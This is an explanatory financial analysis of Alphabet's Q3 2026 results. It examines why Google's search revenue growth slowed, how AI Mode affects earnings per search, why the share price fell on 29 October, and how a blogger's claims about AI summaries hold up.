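Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries that week, according to Rijo (2026) in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, and is introducing ads in the United States that can appear later in a long conversation. It is also developing ways for AI agents to shop and pay on a user's behalf.

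### Clicks and prices

Alphabet left clicks and prices out of its earnings release but included them in the quarterly report (10-Q) it filed the same day. Rijo gives the figures from the filing, and the bottom row of this table shows their product.

| Change from a year earlier | July to September 2026 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | +8% | +11% |
| Average cost-per-click | +4% | +4% |
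| Clicks multiplied by price | +12% | +15% |

For the third quarter, 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12, which matches the 12% growth in search revenue. The nine-month figures fit nearly as well. Search revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $161.5 billion, according to Game Industry Library, and the three quarters of 2026 add up to about $187 billion, an increase of 15.8%. Rounding in the click and price figures can explain the small difference.

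The nine months include the slower third quarter, so clicks must have grown by more than 11% in the first half. If each quarter of 2025 had about the same number of clicks, first-half growth was about 12.5%. The slowdown during 2026 therefore came from clicks, whose growth fell by more than four percentage points, while growth in price stayed at about 4%.

A comparison with the third quarter of 2025 gives the opposite result. Clicks and prices each rose 7% in that quarter. A year later, clicks were growing slightly faster and prices more slowly, so slower price growth accounts for the drop from 15% growth to 12%. The number of ad clicks was still rising in both comparisons.

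Separating clicks from prices also helps in judging Schindler's reasons. Suppose a German advertiser pays Google one euro for a click. If the euro weakens, Google records fewer dollars for that click, but still one click. Exchange rates can therefore lower the average price in dollars, but they cannot explain why clicks grew more slowly.

In July, Ashkenazi expected exchange rates to start reducing revenue growth. If they did, prices in advertisers' own currencies must have risen faster in the third quarter than before, because the dollar price kept rising at about 4%.

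Clicks could fall if advertisers cut their spending, because their ads would appear less often. They could also fall if people using AI Mode see fewer ads or ignore more of them. The two causes can't be separated using the published figures, because Alphabet reports one total for clicks and doesn't break it down by industry or type of search.

### What Google earned per search

Paid clicks rose 8%, so paid clicks per search fell only if searches rose by more than 8%. Revenue rose 12%, so revenue per search fell only if searches rose by more than 12%.

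Suppose searches grew 15%. Paid clicks per search would then have changed by a factor of 1.08 ÷ 1.15, or 0.94, a fall of about 6%. Revenue per search would have changed by 1.12 ÷ 1.15, or 0.97, a fall of about 3%. Higher prices would have made up for roughly half of the missing clicks. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumed growth in searches | Paid clicks per search | Revenue per search |
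|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3% | +7% |
| 8% | no change | +4% |
| 12% | −4% | no change |
| 15% | −6% | −3% |
| 20% | −10% | −7% |

Nobody outside Google knows which row is closest. "The fastest growth in five years" doesn't help much without the growth rates for those years. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, concludes that AI Mode is growing faster than it earns. That is a reasonable reading of what Schindler said, but it covers only AI Mode and doesn't tell us whether the average for all of Google's searches fell.

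This calculation would be inexact even with the true number of searches, because Alphabet's count of paid clicks includes those in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. If a tenth of the clicks came from those services and rose 30%, clicks on search ads would have risen less than 6%, and the drop per search would be larger than the table shows. If clicks in those services grew slowly, the drop would be smaller.

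It is also unclear what Pichai counts as a search. Gadget Hacks points out that Google didn't specify in its remarks to investors whether a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a new query. According to GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, Google does count each follow-up separately in Search Console, the tool that shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in.

If Pichai's figure follows the same rule, part of the growth could come from people having conversations where they used to search once. Someone whose single search earned Google $1 might now ask a question and two follow-ups that together earn $1. Google would count three searches instead of one, and its revenue per search would fall by two thirds even though its total revenue stayed the same.

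Follow-ups have become more common. GSC Wizard, which sells software for use with Search Console, examined queries recorded for 155 websites between June 2025 and September 2026. It looked for ones that make sense only as part of a conversation, such as "yes please". Such replies grew 21-fold and follow-up questions 39-fold. The counts started very low because AI Mode had only just launched in the United States, and the increases don't show what share of all searches are follow-ups.

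### Why a search in AI Mode may earn less

Schindler said that AI Mode earns less but did not fully explain why. Some likely reasons follow from what he and Pichai said on the call, and others are outsiders' inferences from how AI Mode works.

The simplest reason AI Mode earns less is that Google has not put many ads in it yet. Pichai compared AI search to the arrival of smartphones, when Google focused first on making search work well and only later on making money from it. The Register reported that Google had tested ads in AI Mode only in the United States before the expansion in late October. It called the expansion worldwide, but Rijo counted ten countries.

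AI Mode had been available around the world for most of a year by the start of the third quarter. If The Register is right about the tests, a search in AI Mode in France or Brazil earned Google nothing from ads on that screen for the whole quarter. That alone could produce a large gap. If 60% of AI Mode searches came from countries without ads, and the other 40% earned as much as ordinary searches, the average AI Mode search would earn 60% less than an ordinary one, even if people who saw ads clicked on them as often as ever.

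Schindler's remark about "upper funnel" queries suggests another reason AI Mode earns less. Marketers describe buying as a funnel, with many vaguely interested people at the top and a few who are ready to pay at the bottom. Someone who asks what kind of boots suit a wet climate is nearer the top than someone who types in a brand, model and size. A shop will usually pay more for a click from the second person, who is more likely to buy. Schindler offered the remark as a reason for optimism, and the idea that upper-funnel queries earn less now is an inference from how advertisers bid.

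In *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel*, Jarboe (2026) advises companies to protect their existing search budgets while they test whether ads at this early stage pay off. Advertisers who follow this advice will spend cautiously in AI Mode at first, but they may bid more if the tests go well. Some of the gap could therefore close without any change in how people search.

AI Mode may also have fewer places for ads, although Google has not given this as a reason it earns less. An ordinary results page has room for several ads above the results and more below. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how AI Mode breaks a question into many related searches, runs them and writes a single response. A person planning a hiking trip might once have searched separately for boots, a tent and a rain jacket, and seen new ads each time. In AI Mode she could ask about all three at once and see one page.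 On a large scale, this would tend to reduce the number of searches, but Pichai said they were growing unusually fast.

People might also click on fewer of the ads they do see, because the answer has already given them what they wanted. UBS's former Google advertising executive predicted this in 2023, but there is still little public evidence for it in AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen found no change in ad clicks, but their finding was about AI Overviews.

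The effect of AI Mode's longer questions is harder to predict. A long question about someone's travel plans may not match anything advertisers have bid on. But Google also learns much more from it about what the person wants, which is why Schindler expected Gemini to help sell ads on such questions. About one in five AI Mode queries includes voice, an image or a document, according to Kanchwala, and a photograph of a jacket may be a better sign that someone wants to buy one than the word "jacket".

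Google can add ads in more countries fairly quickly, and advertisers can learn what an early question is worth to them. But if people click less because the answer satisfies them, Google has a more lasting problem. Forrester argues that all but one of the reasons Google gave for the slowdown are temporary, and Google's comparison with smartphones implies that the AI Mode gap is temporary too. The comparison is imperfect, because people who searched on a phone still scrolled through a list of links with ads at the top, and AI Mode replaces much of that list with an answer.

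### Extra searches and replaced searches

Google's total revenue can rise even as its average earnings per search fall. This happens if people use AI Mode for questions they would never have typed into ordinary search, because even a small amount of advertising is then extra revenue, an effect called dilution here. In substitution, people use AI Mode in place of searches that would have earned more, and Google loses the difference on each one.

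In this invented example, an ordinary search earns $1 and a search in AI Mode earns $0.40:

| | Ordinary searches | AI Mode searches | All searches | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI Mode | 100 | 0 | 100 | $100 |
| Dilution | 100 | 20 | 120 | $108 |
| Substitution | 80 | 40 | 120 | $96 |

In the dilution case, people make all their old searches and add 20 new ones in AI Mode, and revenue rises 8%. In the substitution case, people move 20 of their old searches to AI Mode and add 20 new ones there, and revenue falls 4%. Total searches rise 20% in both cases, while average revenue per search falls to 90 cents with dilution and 80 cents with substitution. Google could truthfully report strong growth in searches and lower earnings in AI Mode in either case.

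Schindler's statement that most AI Mode searches are incremental supports dilution only if the majority is large enough. In the substitution case, half of the 40 AI Mode searches are new, and Google still loses money. At these prices, Google gains 40 cents from each new search and loses 60 cents each time an AI Mode search replaces an ordinary one, so 60% of AI Mode searches must be new for it to break even.

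More generally, let *r* be what an AI Mode search earns as a fraction of an ordinary one, and let *f* be the share of AI Mode searches that are new. Each AI Mode search brings in *r*, and a share 1 − *f* of them cost Google an ordinary search. Google comes out ahead when

**f > 1 − r**

If 51% of AI Mode searches are new, each one must earn more than 49% of what an ordinary search earns for AI Mode to increase Google's revenue, but if 90% are new, the threshold falls to 10%. Google has disclosed neither the share that are new nor how much each earns relative to an ordinary search, and "the majority" could mean 51% or 90%.

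The way Google counts follow-up questions could also matter. Suppose someone replaces one ordinary search, worth $1, with a conversation of four questions in AI Mode. A simple count would treat three of the four, or 75%, as incremental searches. But if each of the four earns 20 cents, Google makes 80 cents, which is 20 cents less than it would have made from the ordinary search.

Schindler's two main statements are also slightly hard to reconcile. If every search in AI Mode were new, AI Mode could only add to revenue, so it is not obvious how it could slow revenue growth. One possible explanation is that some AI Mode searches replace searches that earn more, since Schindler said only that the "majority" were new.

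But growth can slow without any substitution. Suppose Google starts with 100 searches at $1 each and people add 10 ordinary searches the next year. Revenue rises from $100 to $110, or 10%. The year after that, they add 20 searches, all in AI Mode at 40 cents each. Revenue rises by $8 to $118, or about 7%. Searches grew faster than the year before and revenue grew more slowly, even though AI Mode replaced no ordinary searches. Schindler's answer is as consistent with this explanation as it is with substitution.

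The effect on revenue also depends on which searches AI Mode replaces. The example gives every ordinary search the same value, but Google has historically shown ads on only about 20% of searches, as Anmuth of JP Morgan noted in April. If the average search earns $1, those with ads earn $5 on average and the rest earn nothing. At 40 cents per AI Mode search, Google gains 40 cents when AI Mode replaces a search without ads, but loses $4.60 when it replaces a shopping search that would have earned $5. A small number of shopping searches could therefore affect revenue more than a large number of questions about history or the weather.

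An outsider trying to tell dilution from substitution would need to know whether people make fewer ordinary searches after they start using AI Mode, especially searches for things to buy. A fall would point to substitution, though the comparison could mislead because early users of AI Mode may differ from everyone else. Google would also have to publish what it earns from the average ordinary search and the average AI Mode search, and explain how it decides that a search is incremental.

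Google could get the clearest answer by hiding AI Mode from a random group of users for several months and comparing its total ad revenue per person in that group with the figure for users who still had it. If it earned more from the people without AI Mode, substitution would be costing it more than the extra searches brought in. The comparison would count every ad a person clicked on, so it would also include clicks that lead to the later purchases Schindler expects to follow from early questions. Google often tests changes on a small group of searchers and compares them with everyone else, as the search journalist Barry Schwartz explained in a passage Rijo quotes. It may well have run this experiment already, but on 28 October it gave investors no figures from such an experiment.

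## The share price fall of 29 October and how analysts explained it

Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $324.89 on Wednesday 28 October, just before the company published its results. By about six o'clock that evening in New York, they had fallen 10.46% to $290.91, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). They closed on Thursday at $283.82, down 12.6% from Wednesday's close. Their previous worst day was in March 2020, when they fell 11.6%, according to *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

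Lichtenberg put the loss in Alphabet's market value at about $482 billion, and Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, put it at nearly $500 billion. The Los Angeles Times had estimated $511 billion five minutes after trading opened, and Forbes $480 billion in the early afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). As in July, estimates vary with the time of day and the number of shares counted.

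*Alphabet loses nearly $500 billion in market value* (Quasim, 2026) reports that the fall was the second-largest one-day loss of market value for any company, after the $598 billion that the chipmaker Nvidia lost in January 2025. Alphabet's size is a large part of the reason. It was worth about $3.8 trillion on Wednesday, so even a 3% fall would have cost its shareholders more than $100 billion.

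The shares had also been falling for months. They closed on Wednesday about 20% below the record of $408.61 set in May, and on Thursday 31% below it. About two thirds of the decline since May therefore happened before the third-quarter results were released.

The fall on 29 October was specific to Alphabet. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 0.3% even though four in five of its stocks rose, and it would have risen without Alphabet, according to the Associated Press market report in Fortune. KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, rose 5.5% after reporting better profits than analysts expected. Its rise suggests that investors had not turned against AI spending in general that day.

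### A paper loss and a very good quarter for cloud

Alphabet earned $2.12 per share, down from $2.87 a year earlier and below the roughly $3.02 that analysts expected. Much of that shortfall was unrelated to Google's performance.

Alphabet owns stakes in other companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic, and must count changes in their value as profit or loss even when it sells nothing. The stakes produced a gain of about $99 billion in the second quarter, 凤凰网 reported, and a loss of $8.66 billion in the third. Alphabet attributed the loss to SpaceX, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026).

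The paper loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Huamani's Associated Press report, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), put the reduction at 55 cents per share. Without the loss, earnings would have been $2.67 per share, still 35 cents below the forecast, so it explains about three fifths of the miss.

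The loss on Alphabet's shareholdings also explains why profit fell while the business grew. The shareholdings had gained $10.73 billion in the same quarter of 2025, Xinhua reported, so the swing from gain to loss was $19.4 billion. Net income fell by only $8.5 billion, and operating income, which excludes these investments, rose 30% to $40.6 billion.

Google Cloud had its best quarter yet. Its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, about $1.9 billion more than analysts expected. Its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, and its operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. Cloud accounted for about 62% of the growth in Alphabet's total revenue over the year.

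Cloud revenue beat its forecast by more dollars than search revenue missed its own. Total revenue was still about $400 million below the $127.97 billion analysts expected, so some of Alphabet's other businesses must also have fallen short. YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9%, which some analysts found disappointing.

Even the cloud figure disappointed some investors. Mark Shmulik, the Bernstein analyst who had warned about Google's ad prices in 2023, wrote that institutional investors had been hoping for growth of more than 115%, according to MarketWatch. The published consensus is an average of analysts' forecasts, and investors may expect something different.

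### Analysts who blamed search

Shmulik saw far more bad news than good in the results and called the slowdown in search growth from 17% to 12% a "material deceleration". David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, thought the cloud results gave real reason to think Alphabet could start to take the lead in AI from Microsoft. "The problem is everything else," he said, according to Huamani. Wagner said investors needed to see search growth speed up because so many people were worried that AI was hurting Google's main business.

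Jeffrey Wlodarczak, the chief executive of Pivotal Research, expected pessimists to call this the first quarter in which AI was "starting to seriously hurt" search, though he didn't necessarily agree with them.

Nick Jones of BNP Paribas wrote that the results had probably revived the fear that ChatGPT or Muse, an AI agent from Meta, was taking business from Google search. Investors also feared that if agents did most of people's browsing and shopping, Google would have fewer people to show ads to. Pichai's announcement that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years is evidence against a general move to ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss of shopping searches, which earn the most.

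Search growth fell by five percentage points between the second quarter and the third. Justin Post and Nitin Bansal of Bank of America estimated that changes in exchange rates accounted for about two of those points. They attributed most of the other three to a comparison with a year earlier that was two points tougher, because growth had sped up in the third quarter of 2025.

That leaves about one point, or less than $600 million of revenue, for everything else. Post and Bansal wrote that, by Google's indication, the shift of traffic to AI Overviews slowed growth slightly. They thought the effect was probably bigger outside the United States, where Google was only starting to put more ads in the summaries. Schindler's own answer on the call was about AI Mode.

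By this estimate AI was a minor cause of the slowdown, but the shares fell because search did worse than investors expected, and AI may explain more of that shortfall than of the slowdown itself. Ashkenazi had warned analysts in July about the tougher comparison and exchange rates, so their 15% growth forecast should already have allowed for them. The missing three points came from things they had not foreseen. Obvious candidates are low earnings from AI Mode and the cuts by advertisers that Schindler mentioned, and the dollar may have moved more than analysts assumed.

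Post kept his recommendation to buy the shares but cut his price target, the price he expects them to reach, from $430 to $380. He reduced the multiple of 2027 earnings he used to value the shares from 27 to 24, citing the "slowdown in high-margin search growth". Dividing each target by its multiple gives expected earnings of about $15.90 per share before the results and $15.80 after them, so his profit forecast hardly changed and almost all of the cut came from the lower multiple.

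Bank of America also estimated that the after-hours share price valued Google's core search business at about ten times its annual earnings. The S&P 500 was trading at 18.7 times expected earnings, and energy companies, its cheapest sector, at 13 times. Google search has no separate share price, so the bank estimated the value of Google Cloud and Alphabet's other businesses and treated the remainder as the value of search. Its estimate for 2027 includes $75 billion from selling TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, to outside customers. If cloud and the chips are worth less than the bank estimated, investors were paying more for search than its figure suggests.

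Post's new target was 34% above Thursday's close, so he evidently thought the shares were worth more than the market did. In *Alphabet Lost a Record $500 Billion in a Day*, Jadeja (2026) asked whether the fall was a buying opportunity and suggested that the results were more complicated than Wall Street's reaction implied.

Some news coverage overstated what Google had admitted. Quasim wrote that Schindler had told investors AI Mode was reducing revenue from ads beside traditional results, which would mean that AI Mode was replacing traditional searches. Schindler had said that AI Mode earns less and that most searches there are additional.

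### Analysts who blamed spending

Miller's report for Fox Business attributed the fall to worries about how much Alphabet was spending on AI. Ryan Lee, a senior vice president at the fund company Direxion, called the results a "bad combination" because Alphabet was using up cash without earning enough from AI or growing fast enough elsewhere to make up for it.

The table shows, in billions of dollars, how quickly the cash disappeared. Its main source is Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and some entries are calculated by adding or subtracting others.

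| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| July to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Capital expenditure more than doubled in a year and exceeded the operating profit of Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, by $12.2 billion.

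Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, which left $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months. If its operations brought in $42 billion again, free cash flow for that quarter would be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion. Ashkenazi told analysts that she still expected capital expenditure to "increase significantly" in 2027.

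Some of the cash shortfall may be temporary. About $17.4 billion went into working capital, which includes unsold goods and bills that customers haven't paid. Without that, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8.4 billion. Alphabet's unsold goods grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. The company did not explain the increase in its results, but it now sells TPUs as complete systems. If these are what it has been stockpiling, it will get the cash back when it sells them.

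Alphabet covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no shares, although it had been doing so a year earlier. Buybacks increase the part of the business that each remaining share represents, and selling new shares reduces it. The new shares came to only about 0.3% of Alphabet's market value, so the dilution can't have mattered much by itself, but the company had gone from returning cash to its shareholders to raising it from them.

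Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company had agreed to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services and had signed $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that had not yet started. Together these commitments come to more than $1 trillion, spread over many years. Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It has to pay these only if those companies fail to.

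Three months earlier, Alphabet's purchase commitments and other obligations had totalled more than $800 billion, according to Fortune (2026). But customers had signed contracts that should bring the company $567.7 billion in future revenue. Whether the commitments look reckless depends largely on whether those customers pay and whether others sign contracts too.

High interest rates made all this harder for investors to accept. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the return investors get for lending to the government, had passed 5.30% earlier in October, its highest level since 2002. When a safe bond pays that much, investors want a higher return from risky shares and find profits many years away less attractive. Alphabet could manage the interest itself, since $28.7 billion of new debt at 5% would cost about $1.4 billion a year and the company was making $40 billion in operating profit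 every quarter.

Rising interest rates can't have caused the fall on 29 October, because the ten-year yield dropped from 5.05% to 4.94% that day, which would normally help share prices.

Alphabet's spending plan wasn't new either. The company had set its 2026 range in July, when the shares fell despite strong search growth, and Ashkenazi's warning about 2027 repeated what she had said before. Investors did learn on 28 October that free cash flow had worsened and commitments had grown, but the clearest surprise was the weak search growth. This suggests that weak search growth did more than spending to start the fall, though spending helps explain why the shares fell so far.

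### How a $1.6 billion shortfall can go with a $500 billion loss

Search revenue was about $1.6 billion lower than analysts expected, and Alphabet lost roughly 300 times that much in market value. A one-time shortfall would not explain a fall of this size if search revenue then matched forecasts.

Shareholders, however, are paying for all of a company's future cash, and a poor quarter can change what they expect from every later one. Suppose a company will produce cash *C* next year, the amount grows at a rate *g* every year after that, and investors want a yearly return of *r*, known as the discount rate. They divide next year's cash by 1 + *r*, the following year's by (1 + *r*)², and so on, because money that arrives later is worth less to them today. As long as *r* is larger than *g*, the endless series adds up to *C* ÷ (*r* − *g*), or:

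**value = cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth)**

Because the gap between the discount rate and growth is small, a small change in either has a large effect on a company's value. Suppose investors want a return of 9% a year and expect growth of 5%, a gap of 4 percentage points. A company that will produce $152 billion next year is then worth $3.8 trillion, about what Alphabet was worth before the results. If investors lower their growth forecast by 0.58 points, to 4.42%, the gap widens to 4.58 points and the company's value falls by about $480 billion, or 12.7%, to $3.32 trillion.

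These inputs are invented, and Alphabet's actual free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $19.7 billion, far below $152 billion. At a gap of 4 points, that would make the company worth less than $500 billion. Investors were clearly counting on much more cash once Alphabet had finished building its data centres. A share price that depends so heavily on cash expected in distant years can fall a long way when investors become slightly less confident about those years.

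The formula also helps estimate how much of the loss the search shortfall could explain. A shortfall of $1.6 billion every quarter would reduce Alphabet's revenue by $6.4 billion a year. Even if all of that would have been spare cash, and the shortfall grew in step with the rest of the business, dividing $6.4 billion by 4% gives a loss of $160 billion, about a third of the actual $480 billion. For search alone to explain more of the loss, investors must expect the shortfall to grow faster than the rest of the business.

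If growth stays lower, the effect on revenue compounds. Google's search revenue over the previous four quarters was about $250 billion. Growing at 15% a year, it would reach about $503 billion in five years. At 12%, it would reach about $441 billion, which is about 12% less. Nobody knows whether search will keep growing at 12%, and one quarter is weak evidence for a five-year trend. But the share price can fall if investors simply think slower growth is more likely than they did the day before.

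### Why nobody can divide the fall exactly

In the valuation example, lower growth accounted for the whole loss. The value would have fallen just as much if growth had stayed at 5% but investors had raised their required return from 9% to 9.58%, perhaps because they were worried about the company's debts, or if only next year's cash flow had changed and was 12.7% lower. The share price alone can't show which of these changed, and on a real trading day all three can change at once.

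The timing of the fall doesn't help much to show whether investors were reacting to Alphabet's search revenue or to its spending, because the company published both in the same release on Wednesday evening. More than four fifths of the fall had happened by about six o'clock.

Even if we knew exactly how investors had changed their forecasts, the share of the fall attributed to each cause would depend on which was counted first, and neither order is more correct. Suppose heavier spending cuts expected cash flow by 5% and slower search growth widens the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate from 4 points to 4.35. Together they reduce the company's value by 12.6%, or about $480 billion. Spending accounts for $190 billion of that loss if it is counted first, but only about $175 billion if search is counted first, because the 5% cut then applies to a company that is already worth less.

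The two causes also make each other worse. Search has long been Alphabet's main source of profit, so slower growth there leaves less money for data centres, and Alphabet has to borrow more or sell more shares, as Lee's "bad combination" implies. The spending makes investors less patient with search. A company with plenty of spare cash could have asked them to wait while it worked out how to sell ads in AI Mode, but Alphabet was also asking them to wait for the data centres to pay off.

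Some of the AI spending also goes into search itself, where Google hopes better answers will lead people to search more. If those searches replace ones that earn more, Alphabet is paying to weaken the business that funds the investment. But the spending could look sensible in a few years if they are mostly extra searches that will carry more ads later. Investors' views of AI Mode therefore affect how much of the fall they blame on search rather than spending.

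A lower share price adds to the cost of raising money by selling new shares. Raising $12.4 billion would have taken about 38 million new shares at Wednesday's closing price and nearly 44 million at Thursday's.

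## Kennedy's argument of 30 October, checked claim by claim

Kennedy's post opens with the "nearly 13%" fall in Google's shares and the $500 billion loss of market value, citing the Wall Street Journal. He writes that "a major part of the reason" is that the AI summaries at the top of Google's results keep users from clicking through to a page with ads, as had already happened to media companies. He takes the figures for publishers' losses from Axios and the account of Google's losses from AJ Dellinger at Gizmodo. He argues that Google can't abandon AI search because its users would move to another AI service. He closes with Reddit's plan to make people log in and a remark about waiting "for the AI bubble to burst".

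Kennedy is right about the size of the fall in Alphabet's shares. Small publishers did lose 60% of their search referrals in two years, though AI answers explain only part of that loss. He links the two declines by claiming that AI summaries are now hurting Google, which is the weaker part of his argument.

### How AI Mode became "AI summaries"

Schindler told analysts on 28 October that searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones, and gave this as one of three reasons for slower growth. Kennedy instead blames AI Overviews, the summaries above the links. Schindler had said a year earlier that Overviews made money at "approximately the same rate" as traditional search. Newton (2026), in *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common*, a column for the newsletter Platformer, thought the contrast with that earlier statement was one reason the AI Mode remark attracted so much attention.

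Kennedy seems to have got the mix-up from Gizmodo. Dellinger (2026), in *Google Eats Its Own Tail (and Profits) With AI Summaries*, correctly names AI Mode at the start of his second paragraph. But in the next sentence he says Schindler blamed "AI-generated responses", which Dellinger says Google now gives to nearly every search. That sounds like AI Overviews, which appear unprompted. It also exaggerates how common they are, since Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Kennedy quotes the second sentence but not the first, so the name "AI Mode" never appears in his post.

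In the sentence Kennedy quotes, Dellinger also writes that Google missed "its revenue projections". But the forecast of 15% growth in search came from Wall Street analysts, as Dellinger writes one paragraph later. Missing that forecast shows only that outsiders had expected more, whereas missing an internal projection would suggest that Google's managers had misjudged what AI Mode would earn.

Kennedy's version still has some support. An overview could cost Google money by leading people into AI Mode, where Google earns less. Bank of America's analysts also thought the shift towards AI Overviews had slowed growth slightly. But Google has admitted to lower earnings only in AI Mode, and Agarwal and Sen found no change in ad clicks when they removed the overviews.

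The Register's report named AI Mode correctly but left out Schindler's other two reasons. Three weeks later, Landymore (2026), in the Futurism article *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, made much the same argument as Kennedy. He wrote that people who read an AI Overview don't need to scroll down to the links "where the ads are displayed", and supported this with Schindler's remark, which was about AI Mode. But Google also sells ads above the overviews and, in some countries, inside them, so a person who never scrolls can still see ads.

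### Where the missing click would have led

Kennedy writes that the summaries stop people from "clicking through to a page that would serve up some ads". This describes a newspaper's loss well, but Google makes most of its advertising money on its own pages, and a user who stays on the results page still sees its ads. Google's ads brought in $82.0 billion from July to September, 凤凰网 reported, and search accounted for 77% of that.

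The description fits Google Network better, because an AI Overview that keeps someone from opening a newspaper article can also cost Google its share of the ad revenue there. But Network brought in only $7.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a ninth as much as search, and that was down 1% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land. In the first quarter, its revenue had fallen 4%.

For the third quarter, Alphabet's filing gives the changes in the number of ads and their price, which Rijo sets beside the figures for search:

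| Change from a year earlier, July to September 2026 | Google Search and other | Google Network |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Paid clicks +8% | Impressions −14% |
| Average price | Cost-per-click +4% | Cost-per-impression +14% |
| Volume multiplied by price | +12% | −2% |

Google showed far fewer ads on its partners' sites and apps, but advertisers paid much more for each one. These effects nearly cancel out, so Network revenue can't have changed much.

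We would expect the drop in impressions if AI answers were keeping people away from websites. AdSense, which places ads on websites, shrank, while AdMob, which places them in apps, grew. People don't usually open an app from a page of search results, so AI answers would hurt AdSense much more than AdMob.

However, AdSense could have shrunk because websites put fewer ads on each page. That would reduce impressions without any loss of readers, and it could also raise prices as advertisers competed for fewer places. Some publishers may have moved their ad space to Google's competitors, and others may have lost readers to social video. The filing's figures can't separate these causes from the effect of AI answers.

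This effect is too small to support Kennedy's argument. Even if AI answers had caused the whole 14% drop and prices had stayed the same, Network would have lost about $1 billion in the quarter, and Google would have paid part of that to its partners anyway. The $1.6 billion shortfall that disappointed investors was in search, not Network, so fewer ads on newspaper pages cannot have caused it.

Kennedy may have used "page that would serve up some ads" loosely, to mean another page of Google results. A person never sees that page when one question in AI Mode replaces several searches. This would plausibly explain why AI Mode earns less, but it is harder to reconcile with Pichai's statement that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, unless many of the new searches are follow-up questions.

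### What publishers lost and what Google lost

Kennedy writes that the summaries are doing "exactly the same" to Google as to media companies, but the effects are very different in size. Large publishers, which did best in Chartbeat's data, lost 22% of their search referrals in two years. A 22% fall from the third quarter of 2025 would have left Google's search revenue at about $44 billion. It was actually $63.35 billion, about 2.5% below a forecast, and clicks on Google's ads were up 8% from a year before.

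Google also has ways to respond that publishers lack. It can put more ads in AI Mode or move them, for example into the text of the answer. A newspaper can't sell an ad inside Google's summary of its article. It can opt out of the summaries, at some risk to its traffic, or try to get Google to pay for its work, as CNN did.

The comparison has a better case than the one Kennedy makes for it. Suppose someone wants to know which boots suit a wet climate. In the past she might have read a review in a magazine that earned money from the ads on the page, then clicked on an ad that a shop had paid Google to show. Now AI Mode recommends a pair, and she goes straight to a shop she already knows. Because of that one answer, the magazine and Google each lose a click that would have earned them money.

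This argument can hold even if Google's revenue grows. More searches and higher prices per click can raise revenue while leaving it lower than it would have been without AI Mode. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Wikipedia's German articles to estimate what its traffic would have been without AI Overviews, but nobody outside Google has a similar comparison for ad revenue. If substitution outweighs the extra searches, Kennedy is right that Google's own answers are costing it money, even in a quarter when search grew 12%. If it doesn't, Google gains slightly, whereas publishers got no such benefit from the summaries.

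Kennedy was also writing about Google's share price, which a 2.5% shortfall can hurt much more than it hurts the accounts. Newton attributed most of the fall to worries about spending on AI, though he gave no breakdown, and the weak search figures were the clearer surprise that evening. Kennedy's phrase "a major part of the reason" would have been reasonable if he had written "AI Mode" instead of "AI summaries", although nobody can measure how large a part AI Mode played.

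### Whether Google could give up AI search

Kennedy's evidence that Google's users would leave is his own experience. His main search engine is now Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, although he always asks it for links to credible sources. Similarly, when Newton first used ChatGPT, it seemed obvious to him that it answered a wide variety of questions better than Google, and he thinks Google was always going to have to respond.

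Other evidence supports them, at least on the demand for chatbots. Google's own Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, Xinhua reported. Apple's Eddy Cue blamed AI tools when searches in Safari fell in April 2025, and research cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that people used traditional search less after they took up chatbots. Publishers still get less than 1% of their referrals from chatbots, but that is a poor measure of how many people use them, because a person who is satisfied with a chatbot's answer doesn't click on anything.

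None of this shows what people would do if Google removed its AI answers. Agarwal and Sen's experiment comes closest to testing that, and it counts against Kennedy. People were no less satisfied without AI Overviews, and many of those sent to AI Mode for every search found a way to avoid it. Montti (2026) called AI Mode a poor user experience in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, which appears to describe the same experiment. But people who are forced to use AI Mode for everything, including looking up a shop's opening hours, may dislike it more than people who choose it for difficult questions. Two weeks is also a short time for people to switch search engines, and a public announcement that Google was dropping AI would be much harder to miss than a hidden AI Overview.

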